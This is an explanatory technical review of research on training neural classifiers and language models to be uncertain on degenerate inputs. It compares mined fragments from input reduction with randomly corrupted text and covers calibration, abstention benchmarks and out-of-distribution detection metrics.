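# Mined degenerate inputs versus random corruptions for teaching models to be uncertain

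## How models are trained to be uncertain, and how the result is measured

A neural network classifier takes an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, and returns a probability for each answer on a fixed list. Classifiers often give one answer a high probability even when every answer on the list is wrong. This can happen when the input is static, a scrambled sentence, or a picture of an object absent from the training data. Language models have a similar weakness and tend to answer even when a question has no answer. One remedy is to add such inputs, called negative examples, to the training data and reward the model for being uncertain about them or for abstaining (declining to answer).

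The easiest way to make negative examples is random corruption, where an engineer shuffles or deletes parts of an input, or adds noise, without using the model. Mined negatives take more work, because researchers must search, with a model's help, for inputs that the model handles wrongly or that are hard for it. Researchers also collect real data from outside the model's field, and write or generate questions that have no answer. Models learn quite different things from these sources, but the training is much the same for each.

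### One unit of probability to share out

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) demonstrated the failure by feeding 10,000 images of random noise to a network trained to read handwritten digits. They counted an error whenever the network gave any digit a probability above 0.5. The error rate was 98.35%, and the average probability on those errors was 92.8%. The network labelled 45.3% of the misclassified images as 5s and none as 8s. They placed such images in a "rubbish class" of degenerate inputs, which a person would not assign to any of the categories. An input is degenerate when it has the correct format but lacks the information needed to answer.

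Part of the trouble is arithmetic. The network computes a raw score z for each of K classes, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k) / [exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K)]

Softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. If the scores for cat, dog and horse are 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The confidence is the largest probability, here 0.67. The entropy, −Σ p_k log p_k, measures how spread out the distribution is. Here it is 0.83, using natural logarithms. It would be 0 if one class had all the probability and log 3, about 1.10, if each class had a third. With scores of 6, 1 and 0, the confidence rises to 0.99 and the entropy falls to 0.06.

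Subtracting 8 from each of the first three scores gives −6, −7 and −8 but leaves the probabilities unchanged, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. The probabilities therefore reflect weak evidence for every animal only when the scores are also nearly equal. This is only part of the explanation. When Goodfellow and colleagues replaced the softmax with a separate yes-or-no output for each digit, so that the network could reject all ten, it still erred on 68% of the noise images.

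Ordinary training minimises −log p_y, where y is the correct class, and every training example has a correct class. This relies on what *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) calls the closed-set assumption, that the inputs a model meets in use come from the same distribution as its training inputs. Under that assumption every input belongs to one of the classes, so the loss has no term that penalises confidence on an input that belongs to none.

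### Why calibration does not suffice

An alternative that takes less compute is to leave the network unchanged and correct its confidence afterwards. A model is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, so that predictions made with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. The standard correction is temperature scaling, which *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) describes as dividing all the scores by one constant T before the softmax, with T chosen to give the lowest loss on validation data. This changes how peaked the probabilities are but not which class is predicted.

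Suppose a photograph of a cat and a patch of static both receive the scores 6, 1 and 0. Dividing the scores by T = 2 lowers the confidence from 0.99 to 0.88 for both inputs, and T = 5 lowers it to 0.60 for both. No value of T gives the static a lower confidence than the cat. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) likewise object, in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, that temperature scaling fits the confidence distribution as a whole and does not reduce overconfidence on specific inputs. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, study networks built from ReLU units, a very common piecewise-linear component. They prove that, under mild conditions, multiplying almost any input by a large enough number drives the confidence towards 1, and dividing the scores by a fixed T does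 not prevent this.

Experiments on shifted data support this argument. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested models for satellite images and fitted the temperature on clean data. Under moderately severe cloud, one model's calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was 0.400 before the correction and 0.403 after. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) found that under severe shifts such corrections can make a model's calibration worse. This evidence is somewhat indirect, since a clouded or distorted image usually still has a correct label. The argument also doesn't apply to methods that compute a separate temperature for each input. One of them, energy-based calibration, fits its correction using unrelated images as well as ordinary ones, so it already relies on a kind of negative example.

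### The shared objective

Most of the training methods fit one formula. The model minimises

average of L(f(x), y) over ordinary examples + λ × average of L_neg(f(x′)) over negative examples

where f(x) is the model's output, L is the ordinary loss, L_neg is a penalty for being too sure, and λ sets how much the negative examples count. The first term is indispensable, because a model could satisfy the other one perfectly by being uncertain about everything.

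Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, set the penalty weight λ to 0.5 for images and 1.0 for text, which hardly reduced accuracy on ordinary data. Hein and colleagues set λ to 1 and filled half of each training batch with noise images. Feng and colleagues set it to 0.001 or 0.0001 and alternated two batches of ordinary examples with two of negative ones. These values are not comparable because the penalties differ in form and scale.

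On negative examples, Hendrycks and colleagues train the model towards a uniform distribution, using the penalty −(1/K) Σ log p_k. This penalty is 1.41 for the scores 2, 1 and 0 in the example above, and 3.68 for the overconfident scores 6, 1 and 0. Its lowest possible value is 1.10, reached when each probability is one third. Hein and colleagues penalise the logarithm of the largest probability, which is also lowest when all the probabilities are equal. Feng and colleagues reward entropy directly. All three methods have the same ideal output, but they differ in how strongly they correct a model that is still far from it. None of them makes the model abstain by itself, so someone must still choose a confidence threshold below which the system declines to answer.

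Another option is to add an extra class, number K + 1, that means "none of these". Goodfellow and colleagues describe this as the traditional defence against rubbish inputs. The model no longer has to divide all the probability among the K real classes. It can predict the extra class like any other, or the system can use that class's probability to compute a score. Salehi and colleagues list one detector that subtracts the largest probability among the real classes from the probability of class K + 1.

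A uniform output makes little sense for a language model that writes free text, because its probabilities are for the next word fragment and a flat distribution would produce gibberish. Training therefore uses a written abstention as the target answer and applies the ordinary loss to it. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of abstention, describes one project that replaced a model's wrong or uncertain responses with "I don't know" and trained on the result. Another trained models to output "unanswerable" when the accompanying document was empty or picked at random. The main drawback reported in the survey is that models trained this way may start declining questions they could have answered.

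Adversarial training resembles training on negative examples, but it teaches a model to keep its answer while the evidence remains, not to give up the answer when the evidence is gone. An adversarial example is an ordinary input with a small alteration, calculated from the model's own gradients, that causes a mistake. Goodfellow and colleagues trained on an equal mix of clean and altered images and kept the original label y for both, because an image of a 3 with slightly changed pixels is still a 3. The error rate on altered images fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, but the model's average confidence in its remaining mistakes was still 81.4%.

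### What can be wrong with an input

Degenerate inputs are the clearest case for uncertainty, since nobody could answer them. Out-of-distribution inputs, which come from a different kind of data than the model was trained to handle, may be easy for a person to interpret. *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2023) gives the example of a model that recognises certain skin lesions but receives a photograph of another skin condition, or of skin with no lesion. A dermatologist might be able to name the condition, but the right answer is not among those the model can give.

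Unanswerable questions are well-formed and often about ordinary subjects. In an example from *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a dog's owner has a prescription in milligrams per kilogram and asks how much to give, without saying what the dog weighs. *AbstentionBench* contains more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, covering missing context, unclear intent, false premises, questions nobody has answered, matters of opinion, and facts that may have changed since the model's training. Any response that refrains from answering directly counts as abstention, including "I don't know" or a remark that the dog's weight is missing.

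Some questions have a good answer that a given model lacks. Such a question is not strictly a negative example, because a model with more knowledge ought to answer it. *Beyond "I Don't Know"* (2026) points out that existing benchmarks sort questions by type, the same way for every model, and instead examines why a particular model cannot answer. Papers differ on where this category ends. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) places questions about who wrote an invented novel under the limits of model knowledge. It seems better to treat these as questions with a false premise, since no model could know the author of a book that does not exist.

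### Measuring the result

The usual measure for classifiers is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen bad input is ranked as more suspicious than a randomly chosen ordinary one. The ranking can use any score, most often low confidence. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation.

The difference between an unanswerable question and an unknown answer matters in practice. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (Wagner, 2026) tested how well five language models' confidence in their own answers predicted whether the answers were right and whether the questions were answerable. Across the models, the AUROC was 0.64 to 0.84 for telling right answers from wrong ones, but only 0.54 to 0.67 for telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones. A threshold on confidence can therefore catch many wrong answers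 and still let most unanswerable questions through. Confidence does sometimes identify unanswerable questions well. On questions about made-up countries, its AUROC reached 0.90 for the one model tested.

AUROC averages over all thresholds, so it can hide how a detector performs at the one threshold a working system has to use. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues examined a detector for a network trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles, with the threshold set to wrongly flag 5% of ordinary images. The detector missed 4.3% of outliers from one collection of photographs and 50.9% from a collection of house numbers, although its AUROC on the house numbers was fairly high, at 0.90.

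Many papers also report the false positive rate at 95% true positives, written FPR95 or FPR@95, but researchers differ on which inputs count as positives. Hendrycks and colleagues treat outliers as the positives. They set the threshold to catch 95% of outliers and report the share of ordinary inputs wrongly flagged. Hein and colleagues treat ordinary inputs as the positives, so they set the threshold to accept 95% of those and report the share of outliers that are also accepted. *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024), a survey, uses the same convention as Hein and colleagues. *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023) notes that papers that cite one another switch between the two conventions without explanation.

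The two conventions can give very different rates for the same data. Suppose there are 100 ordinary inputs, 90 with a confidence of 0.9 and 10 with a confidence of 0.2, and 100 outliers that all have a confidence of 0.5. Catching 95% of the outliers means flagging everything at 0.5 or below, which includes 10 ordinary inputs, so the rate under the convention of Hendrycks and colleagues is 10%. Accepting 95% of the ordinary inputs means lowering the threshold to 0.2, which also accepts every outlier, so the rate under the convention of Hein and colleagues is 100%. The AUROC is 0.9 either way. The threshold of Hendrycks and colleagues also changes with each new set of outliers, whereas that of Hein and colleagues depends only on ordinary data.

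When a language model abstains in words there may be no score to rank, and researchers count responses instead. Itai and colleagues define two rates:

abstention rate = abstentions on questions that call for abstention / all such questions

over-abstention rate = abstentions on answerable questions / all answerable questions

The abstention rate on questions that warrant abstention should be high, and the over-abstention rate should be low. Neither means much alone, since a model that always replied "I don't know" would score 100% on both. Kirichenko and colleagues call the first rate recall and measure needless abstention by precision, the share of abstentions that were appropriate. Unlike the over-abstention rate, precision depends on the mix of questions in the test. Both groups use another language model to judge whether a response counts as an abstention. The judge in *AbstentionBench*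 agreed with human annotators 88% of the time, so small differences between models may reflect errors by the judge.

The choice of test questions can distort any of these measures. Wagner separated answerable from unanswerable questions in one popular benchmark with an AUROC of 0.87, using only the words of the questions and no language model, because the two sets came from different sources and covered different subjects. A model could score well on that benchmark by learning which subjects unanswerable questions tend to cover. Itai and colleagues guard against this with matched pairs of questions. In one pair, the first question is when the film *Casino Royale* came out, which is ambiguous because several films have that name, and the second is the same question with "2006" added.

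## Input reduction: finding nonsense text that a model still answers confidently

Deleting a word from a question can leave it without a single right answer, but many models go on answering as if nothing had changed. Feng and colleagues exploited this weakness with a search procedure called input reduction, which deletes words from an input one at a time for as long as the model's answer stays the same. The remaining words are often nonsense, yet the model is about as confident as it was with the full text. Feng and colleagues then trained models to be uncertain about these fragments. As a control, they also trained models on text shortened at random, so their paper directly compares mined and random degenerate inputs.

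The original aim was to study interpretation methods, which highlight the words that matter most to a model's prediction. Readers tend to find the highlighted words sensible. If the highlights are right, deleting everything else should leave the important words. In practice, the deletions left words such as "did" and "the".

### Choosing the words to delete

The search needs a score for how much each word matters. Feng and colleagues take the fall in confidence when the word is missing:

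importance of word i = f(y | x) − f(y | x without word i)

Here x is the input, y is the model's original answer, and f(y | x) is the probability the model gives to that answer. Removing a word with a score near zero barely changes this probability, and removing a word with a negative score raises it.

Calculating this exactly means running the model once for every word, and again for every remaining word after each deletion. Cutting a ten-word question down to one word takes 54 runs. Feng and colleagues therefore use an approximation:

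importance of word i ≈ e_i · ∂f(y | x)/∂e_i

The vector e_i is the word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the word inside the model. Its dot product with the gradient estimates how far the probability would fall if the embedding were set to zero, assuming the model behaves linearly over that distance. One forward and one backward pass give the estimates for every word. In the experiments, the approximation picked the same words for deletion as the exact calculation.

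The procedure deletes the lowest-scoring word and runs the model again. If the answer is unchanged, it rescores the remaining words and deletes another. When a deletion changes the answer, the procedure restores that word and stops. The search doesn't use the correct answer. It requires only that the model give the same answer, not that it stay confident, so the method doesn't guarantee the high confidence observed on the fragments.

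Always deleting the least important word can end the search too early, because that deletion may change the answer when another would not. To find shorter fragments, Feng and colleagues added a beam search, which follows several shortened versions at once and considers the k least important words for deletion. They set k to 5 because larger beams gave similar results but took more computation. When fewer than eight words remain, the beam narrows to L − 3, where L is the number of words left, but never below 1. For example, it is 3 for six words and 1 for four or fewer.

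They applied the search to three tasks. In SQuAD, a model reads a paragraph and answers a question by selecting a span of its text. In SNLI, it reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and classifies whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither (the neutral class). In VQA, it answers a question about an image. The search shortened only the question or the hypothesis and left the other input intact. All three models processed text with recurrent networks, an older design than the transformers in current language models.

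### From a valid question to nonsense

One SQuAD paragraph describes where two American football teams practised before a Super Bowl. The Panthers used a facility at San Jose State, and the Broncos used Stanford University. The model predicts where the answer starts and ends in the paragraph, so it has two confidence values at each step.

| Question given to the model | Confidence in start | Confidence in end |
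|---|---|---|
| Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Where did the practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Where did practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| Where did practice the Super Bowl? | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Where did practice the Super? | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Where did practice Super? | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| did practice Super? | 0.40 | 0.50 |

The model selects Stanford University every time. The first deletion removes "Broncos" and makes the question meaningless, because nobody can tell which team it is about. Yet the model scores "Broncos" as the least important word in the question, and its confidence in the start of the answer rises slightly without it. Both confidence values stay at 0.88 or above through five deletions and drop only at the sixth. One possible reason is that "practiced at" appears in the paragraph only before Stanford University,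 so a model could find the answer by matching those words, without the team's name.

In another example, a question about what Tesla spent John Jacob Astor's money on shrank to the single word "did", and the model's confidence in the correct answer rose from 0.78 to 0.91. On average, the search left 2.27 words on SQuAD, 1.50 on SNLI and 2.30 on VQA. Confidence fell slightly on SQuAD and SNLI and rose on VQA. Feng and colleagues found similar results for sentiment analysis and a quiz game.

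Overfitting can make a network overconfident, so they checked whether the models had simply trained for too long. They ran the search on versions of the SQuAD model saved after every pass through the training data, and the early versions gave similar results.

The highlighted words look sensible while the surviving words do not, apparently because importance scores shift after each deletion. In a question about which company won a free advertisement, "advertisement" was the most important word after one deletion and the least important after the next. The search can therefore delete a word that the prediction depended on heavily one step earlier.

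### How people answered the reduced inputs

To check that the fragments were uninformative, Feng and colleagues took 200 correctly answered examples from each task. They gave the originals to one group of crowd workers and the reduced versions to another. On SQuAD, the workers' F1 score, which measures the overlap between their answer and the correct one, fell from 80.58 to 31.72. On VQA, their accuracy fell from 76.11% to 40.60%.

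The SNLI results were less clear-cut. Accuracy fell from 76.40% to 27.66% for entailment but only from 76.20% to 60.60% for contradiction, still well above the one in three expected from guessing. It hardly changed for the neutral class. Some of the fragments still hint at the answer. In one example, the premise describes a man in a black shirt, and the hypothesis that he is wearing a blue shirt is reduced to "blue". A reader could reasonably guess contradiction from that word. The term "degenerate input" therefore fits the SQuAD fragments better than some of the SNLI ones, and training for maximum uncertainty on "blue" teaches the model to ignore a little real evidence.

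In a separate test, workers saw an original example and two shortened versions of equal length, one made by input reduction and one by deleting words at random. They preferred the input-reduction version 53.70% of the time on SQuAD and 61.60% on VQA. On SNLI, they were evenly split for contradiction and neutral examples and preferred the random version for entailment. People thus found the input-reduction versions almost as arbitrary as the random ones.

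### Fine-tuning on the fragments

Feng and colleagues then ran the search on all the training examples and used the results as negative examples. If the beam search found several equally short versions of an input, they kept them all. Starting from the models they had already trained, they maximised

Σ log f(y | x) + λ Σ H(f(y | x̃))

This has the same form as the objective most such methods share, but with the signs reversed, so higher values are better. The reduced inputs x̃ are the negative examples, and H is the entropy of the model's output.

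The training alternated between the two sums, using a separate copy of the Adam optimiser for each. Adam divides every update by a running estimate of the gradient's size, so a constant factor in front of the loss largely cancels out. If λ multiplied the entropy term before Adam computed the update, the reduced examples probably affected training much more than the very small values of λ suggest.

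After fine-tuning, the search could not delete as many words before the answer changed. The mean length of the reduced inputs rose from 2.27 to 4.97 words on SQuAD, from 1.50 to 2.20 on SNLI and from 2.30 to 2.87 on VQA. Accuracy on ordinary examples barely changed, from 77.41 to 78.03 on SQuAD, from 85.71 to 85.72 on SNLI and from 61.61 to 61.54 on VQA. The search now reduced the question about Astor's money only to "spend Astor money on?", where the model's confidence was 0.52. Some inputs did not improve. A VQA question about whether something takes batteries shrank to "batteries" both before and after fine-tuning.

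Feng and colleagues also repeated the tests with people:

| Task | Human accuracy on reduced inputs, before | After | Preference over random deletion, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 31.72 | 51.61 | 53.70 | 62.75 |
| VQA | 40.60 | 51.85 | 61.60 | 61.88 |
| SNLI, entailment | 27.66 | 32.37 | 42.31 | 50.62 |
| SNLI, contradiction | 60.60 | 63.90 | 49.87 | 56.92 |
| SNLI, neutral | 52.66 | 50.50 | 50.64 | 58.94 |

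Human accuracy rose everywhere except in SNLI's neutral class, where it fell by about two points. Part of the improvement must come from length alone, since a five-word fragment usually contains more information than a two-word one. The preference test is more informative because it compares versions with the same number of words. Preference for the mined version grew by about nine points on SQuAD and by seven or eight in each SNLI class, but barely grew on VQA.

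### What the random control leaves open

As a control, Feng and colleagues fine-tuned models on inputs with words deleted at random, cut to the same lengths as the mined fragments. They report that this neither improved accuracy on ordinary examples nor made the reduced inputs longer. They conclude that input reduction effectively generates negative examples to counter overconfidence. People could barely distinguish the two kinds of fragment, so the difference in results presumably comes from how the model responds to them. Perhaps it was already less confident on the random ones.

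This result is weaker than it first appears because the paper gives no figures for the control, so a reader cannot tell whether random deletion had no effect or a small one. The accuracy comparison is also weak evidence, since training on mined fragments left accuracy almost unchanged on SNLI and VQA too, and raised it by only 0.62 points on SQuAD.

The remaining measure, reduced length, is itself obtained by input reduction. One model was trained on the results of this search and then tested with the same search on new questions, while the control model was trained on something else. A fairer test would also have given both models randomly shortened questions, where the control might well have done better. Feng and colleagues did not test either model on shuffled sentences, questions paired with the wrong paragraph, or unanswerable questions written by people. The experiment supports the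 claim that random deletion is poor protection against input reduction, but it leaves open whether mined fragments teach a broader kind of uncertainty.

A short reduced input can also be read as a good sign. In *Mitigating the Inconsistency Between Word Saliency and Model Confidence*, Zhan, Wu and colleagues (2022) count how many unimportant words they can delete before a classifier changes its label. They treat a high count as good because they think a model should keep its label when it loses filler words and change it sooner when it loses important ones. A short reduced input is then a fault only if the deleted words carried meaning, so human tests are needed alongside the length figures.

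In *MASKER*, Moon, Mo and colleagues (2020) compared random and model-guided word removal on an independent measure, although they did not use input reduction. They trained BERT, an early transformer, to classify product reviews and to give a uniform output when about 90% of the words outside a list of keywords were missing. They measured how well the model's confidence separated familiar product categories from categories absent from its training. The AUROC was 80.56% without the extra training, 81.51% with randomly chosen keywords and 82.60% with keywords chosen using the model's attention weights.

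Choosing the words carefully helped, but random choice achieved almost half of the gain. Moon and colleagues also chose keywords without using the model, by a simple count of how characteristic each word was of a category, and this gave 82.54%, practically the same as attention. When they trained sentiment classifiers on one kind of review and tested them on another, random keywords gave higher accuracy than attention-chosen ones in three of the six pairings.

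In a follow-up on question answering, *On the Transferability of Minimal Prediction Preserving Inputs in Question Answering*, Longpre, Lu and DuBois (2020) penalised overconfidence on reduced questions and found that this improved neither generalisation nor robustness to adversarial examples. This is evidence against the idea that removing the flaw makes a model more reliable in general, though it could still help a model recognise unanswerable questions, which is a different ability.

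### Later tests on transformers and language models

Longpre and colleagues found that the fragments persist across random seeds, model architectures, pretraining and the subject matter of the training data. Zhan and colleagues report that a fine-tuned BERT stays highly confident about a film review after the words most important to its prediction are removed. They also deleted up to fifteen of the most important words from each article given to a recurrent news classifier, and most of its confidence values were still above 0.8.

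The search also works on models that produce more than a single label. *Explaining Math Word Problem Solvers* (2023) applied it to a recurrent network that translates arithmetic problems into equations. For half of the problems the network could solve, the search deleted at least 68.1% of the words before the equation became wrong. One problem shrank to "his number0 each his number1 many", and the network still produced the right equation with 99% confidence.

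Input reduction sometimes leaves meaningful text. *Adapt or Get Left Behind* (2019) applied it to a BERT model that classifies the sentiment towards a particular thing mentioned in a sentence, and most of the reduced inputs it discusses had a meaningful interpretation. This may be because sentiment often depends on one or two adjectives, and the procedure could not delete the name of that thing.

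Input reduction has since become a standard diagnostic tool. TextAttack, a software library for attacking language models, includes a version. *Discovering Highly Influential Shortcut Reasoning* (2023) applied a variant to RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, to look for shortcuts that models take. This variant replaces words with blanks instead of deleting them and chooses the words with integrated gradients, another way of estimating each word's importance.

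Delta debugging is a related method that software engineers use to shrink a file that crashes a program. It tries deleting large chunks, then smaller ones, and keeps any deletion that preserves the behaviour of interest. *Data-Driven AI Model Signal-Awareness Enhancement and Introspection* (2021) applies it to models that detect security flaws in code. The test is whether the smallest program that receives the same verdict still contains the flaw, and often it does not. Feng and colleagues teach the model when to be uncertain, whereas this paper adds simplified programs that still deserve their original label to the training data, so the model learns what the evidence looks like.

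Delta debugging needs no gradients or probabilities, so it suits language models that can be observed only through their output. In *How Much Prompt Is Enough?*, Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour (2026) used it on six models with 8 to 72 billion parameters. Their prompt contained a 1,749-character worked example of turning programming requests into logical formulas. They kept deleting parts of the example as long as the model still produced the same formulas for two fixed test items. They could remove between 38.4% and 87.3% of the characters, depending on the model and its sampling temperature. The deletions tended to remove explanatory prose and leave labels and logical expressions.

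This resembles input reduction, but it is not evidence of the same fault, because Alfageeh and colleagues shortened only the worked example and left the requests intact. The models still had the information they needed to answer. They also did not measure confidence, and they used only two test items. Their experiment shows that current language models tolerate heavy deletion in redundant parts of a prompt, but it provides little evidence of how such a model would respond to a question reduced to "did".

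### Whether the fragments are really empty

Feng and colleagues also gave 150 reduced SNLI inputs, fifty from each class, to a model with a different architecture. It made the same prediction as the first model on 81.3% of them. A quirk of one network would be unlikely to carry over so often. But the two models had learned the same task, and SNLI is known to contain patterns that let a model predict many labels from the hypothesis alone. The word "sleeping", for instance, might suggest a contradiction whatever the premise describes. Feng and colleagues did not measure how often the two models agree on randomly shortened inputs, so it is hard to know how much of the 81.3% is due to the search.

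In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) point out that Feng and colleagues never checked whether the fragments reflect real statistical patterns in the data. They investigated this for images using CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They removed the least important pixels from each photograph until only 5% remained. Three networks still classified these remnants with 92% to 95% accuracy, almost the same as for full images, and were slightly more confident. On random sets of the same number of pixels, accuracy fell to 10%, which is chance. Four people classified the selected pixels correctly 19.2% of the time.

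Carter and colleagues then trained new networks using only the selected pixels. These networks were about as accurate on the selected pixels of test images as the original networks were on full images, whereas networks trained on random pixels reached 50% to 54%. Carter and colleagues conclude that the selected pixels contain real signals that people cannot see. But a trained network chose which pixels to keep in each image, so the pattern of kept pixels could itself reveal that network's prediction. When other networks already trained on full images were tested on the pixels selected for one network, accuracy fell from 94.8% to between 25.8% and 29.2%, far below the agreement that Feng and colleagues found for text.

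If fragments do carry real signals, high confidence in them is partly justified within the dataset, even when no person could defend the answer. That confidence becomes a problem when the model is used on data without those signals. Random corruption can reduce reliance on tiny clues, at least when the damaged image still has a right answer for the network to learn. Carter and colleagues trained networks on images with 20% of the pixels deleted at random and kept the original labels. When they also deleted pixels this way at test time, accuracy on distorted images rose by about five or six points, and the networks needed more pixels to reach a confident decision.

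Welbl, Minervini and colleagues (2020), in *Undersensitivity in Neural Reading Comprehension*, raise the more basic objection that reduced inputs are usually unnatural, and it is unclear how a model should respond to text that no one would write. *Towards Verified Robustness under Text Deletion Interventions* gets around this by requiring only that a model not become more confident as words are deleted, so there is no need to decide when a sentence has lost its meaning. The model fails even this test on the Broncos question, because its confidence in the start of the answer rises at the first deletion.

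Welbl and colleagues instead kept the beam search but used it to replace words or names in a question with others of the same type, looking for changes that left the model's answer the same and raised its probability. Asked what Fort Caroline was renamed after a Spanish attack, a BERT model correctly answered San Mateo with 98% probability. When the search replaced "Fort Caroline" with "Robert Oppenheimer", the probability of that answer rose to 99%. Some successful alterations are invalid because the new question is ungrammatical or still has the original answer. When Welbl and colleagues inspected 100 successful alterations of each type, they judged 84% of the name replacements valid, but only 51% of the other word replacements.

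## Shuffled and damaged sentences as training examples

Training on randomly shortened text did not protect Feng and colleagues' models against input reduction, but training on sentences damaged in simple ways can teach a model to be uncertain. In *BERT & Family Eat Word Salad*, Gupta, Kvernadze and Srikumar (2021) trained RoBERTa on text with its words shuffled, sorted, deleted or replaced. Afterwards it recognised nearly all new examples of the same kinds of damage. How well it recognised other kinds depended heavily on which kinds it had trained on.

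### Nine ways to ruin a sentence

Gupta and colleagues made degenerate inputs from ordinary examples of inference, paraphrase detection and sentiment analysis. The inference examples came from SNLI and from MNLI, a similar dataset with more varied text. When the input was a pair of sentences, they damaged only one of them, such as the hypothesis in MNLI.

| Transformation | What it does | Share people found invalid | Predictions kept on MNLI |
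|---|---|---|---|
| Sort | Puts the words in alphabetical order | 94.07% | 79.1% |
| Reverse | Reverses the word order | 95.59% | 76.9% |
| Shuffle | Reorders the words until no two original neighbours remain together | 94.20% | 79.4% |
| Copy and sort | Replaces one sentence with the sorted words of the other | 95.42% | 90.5% |
| Drop | Deletes the less important half of the words | 85.79% | 69.4% |
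| Repeat | Overwrites that half with one of the most important words | 100% | 49.7% |
| Replace | Overwrites that half with random words | 91.21% | 63.0% |
| Copy one | Replaces one sentence with the most important word of the other | 100% | 80.4% |
| Translate | Generates a sentence with a small translation system | 79.92% | 57.0% |

For the two copying transformations, the last column gives the share of pairs the model labelled as entailment, because these transformations leave little or nothing of the original hypothesis.

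The first four transformations do not use the model, but Drop, Repeat, Replace and Copy one use it to rank the words, with much the same gradient estimate as input reduction. They make every change at once without checking whether the model's answer stays the same, so they fall somewhere between random corruption and a real search. For the last transformation, Gupta and colleagues trained a separate phrase-based translation system for each label, using only examples with that label. With so little data, the systems produced broken text containing words typical of the label, such as "The relationship of this is not a thing in the beginning."

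RoBERTa kept its prediction on 79% of MNLI hypotheses after their words were sorted alphabetically, with an average confidence of about 95%. Random guessing would have matched the original prediction a third of the time. In one example, the sorted hypothesis began "back certain distinctions imperative in is looking", and the model still predicted entailment with a probability of 0.97, down from 0.99. Changing the word order preserved 82.4% of predictions on average, compared with 65.6% for the gradient-guided edits.

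People did much worse. Gupta and colleagues asked crowd workers to reconstruct the damaged MNLI examples as well as they could and then label them. The workers chose the correct label 35% of the time, compared with 77% for undamaged examples.

Even so, shuffled sentences still contain information a model can use. Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021), in *UnNatural Language Inference*, trained RoBERTa on MNLI examples whose words were all out of order. The model then labelled 87.7% of ordinary examples correctly, against 90.6% after normal training. Much of the evidence it uses must therefore come from the words, whatever their order. Training a model to be uncertain on such text discards real evidence, as it does with some of the fragments from input reduction.

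### Three remedies compared

Gupta and colleagues tried three ways to make the model reject damaged inputs. The simplest applied a confidence threshold to the existing model. The second trained the model for high entropy on damaged examples, with a weight of 0.1, and then applied a threshold. The third added an "invalid" class. The second and third methods trained on all nine damaged versions of half of the ordinary training examples. Too many gradient-guided examples sometimes caused the model to stop learning and give every input the same label, and using fewer of them solved the problem.

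| Remedy | Accuracy on ordinary MNLI | Invalid MNLI inputs caught | Invalid inputs caught on the other four datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.31% | – | – |
| Threshold alone | 83.40% | 57.95% | 29.20% to 54.68% |
| Entropy training and threshold | 86.11% | 89.22% | 88.72% to 99.43% |
| Extra "invalid" class | 85.44% | 97.10% | 95.24% to 99.78% |

The threshold alone was the worst option on MNLI by both measures. It lowered accuracy by 3.91 points and still missed over 40% of the damaged inputs, because the model's confidence on them was nearly as high as on ordinary text. The extra class caught the most damaged inputs on every dataset.

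Gupta and colleagues write in their abstract that models can learn to recognise invalid inputs without a drop in performance, but their results show a small drop in most cases. Adding an extra class reduced accuracy by 1.87 points on MNLI and 1.26 on sentiment analysis, though not on SNLI. Entropy training led to a slightly smaller drop on MNLI, of 1.20 points, so a developer who rarely expects damaged text might prefer it.

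### Better calibration did not help

They also tested whether ordinary calibration methods would solve the problem. Label smoothing trains the model towards a mixture of the correct label and a uniform distribution. Focal loss gives less weight to examples that the model gets right with high confidence. On ordinary MNLI examples, label smoothing reduced the calibration error from 0.11 to 0.06, focal loss to 0.05 and temperature scaling to 0.09. But calibration barely reduced how often the model kept its prediction when the word order changed, which was 82.35% of the time before calibration and between 80.39% and 81.85% after it.

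This comparison is a weak test of temperature scaling, which cannot change the predicted label and so should leave the rate unchanged. The threshold experiment is a better test, because Gupta and colleagues applied temperature scaling before choosing the threshold, and the method still caught only 57.95% of invalid MNLI inputs. For label smoothing and focal loss, they report only whether predictions changed, so either could have lowered the model's confidence on damaged text without this test detecting it.

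### Training on one kind of damage and testing on the others

The remedies above used the same nine transformations in training and testing. In an appendix, Gupta and colleagues report training models with the extra class on one transformation at a time and testing each model on all nine. The table gives the percentage of invalid inputs caught, rounded to whole numbers. Each row is a training transformation and each column a test transformation.

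| Trained on | Sort | Reverse | Shuffle | Copy and sort | Replace | Repeat | Drop | Copy one | Translate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sort | 100 | 100 | 99 | 99 | 41 | 77 | 29 | 89 | 49 |
| Reverse | 99 | 100 | 99 | 98 | 33 | 75 | 18 | 87 | 46 |
| Shuffle | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99 | 49 | 81 | 33 | 84 | 52 |
| Copy and sort | 75 | 78 | 68 | 100 | 1 | 10 | 1 | 30 | 0 |
| Replace | 50 | 87 | 49 | 4 | 99 | 45 | 19 | 36 | 65 |
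| Repeat | 81 | 97 | 79 | 99 | 22 | 100 | 33 | 99 | 58 |
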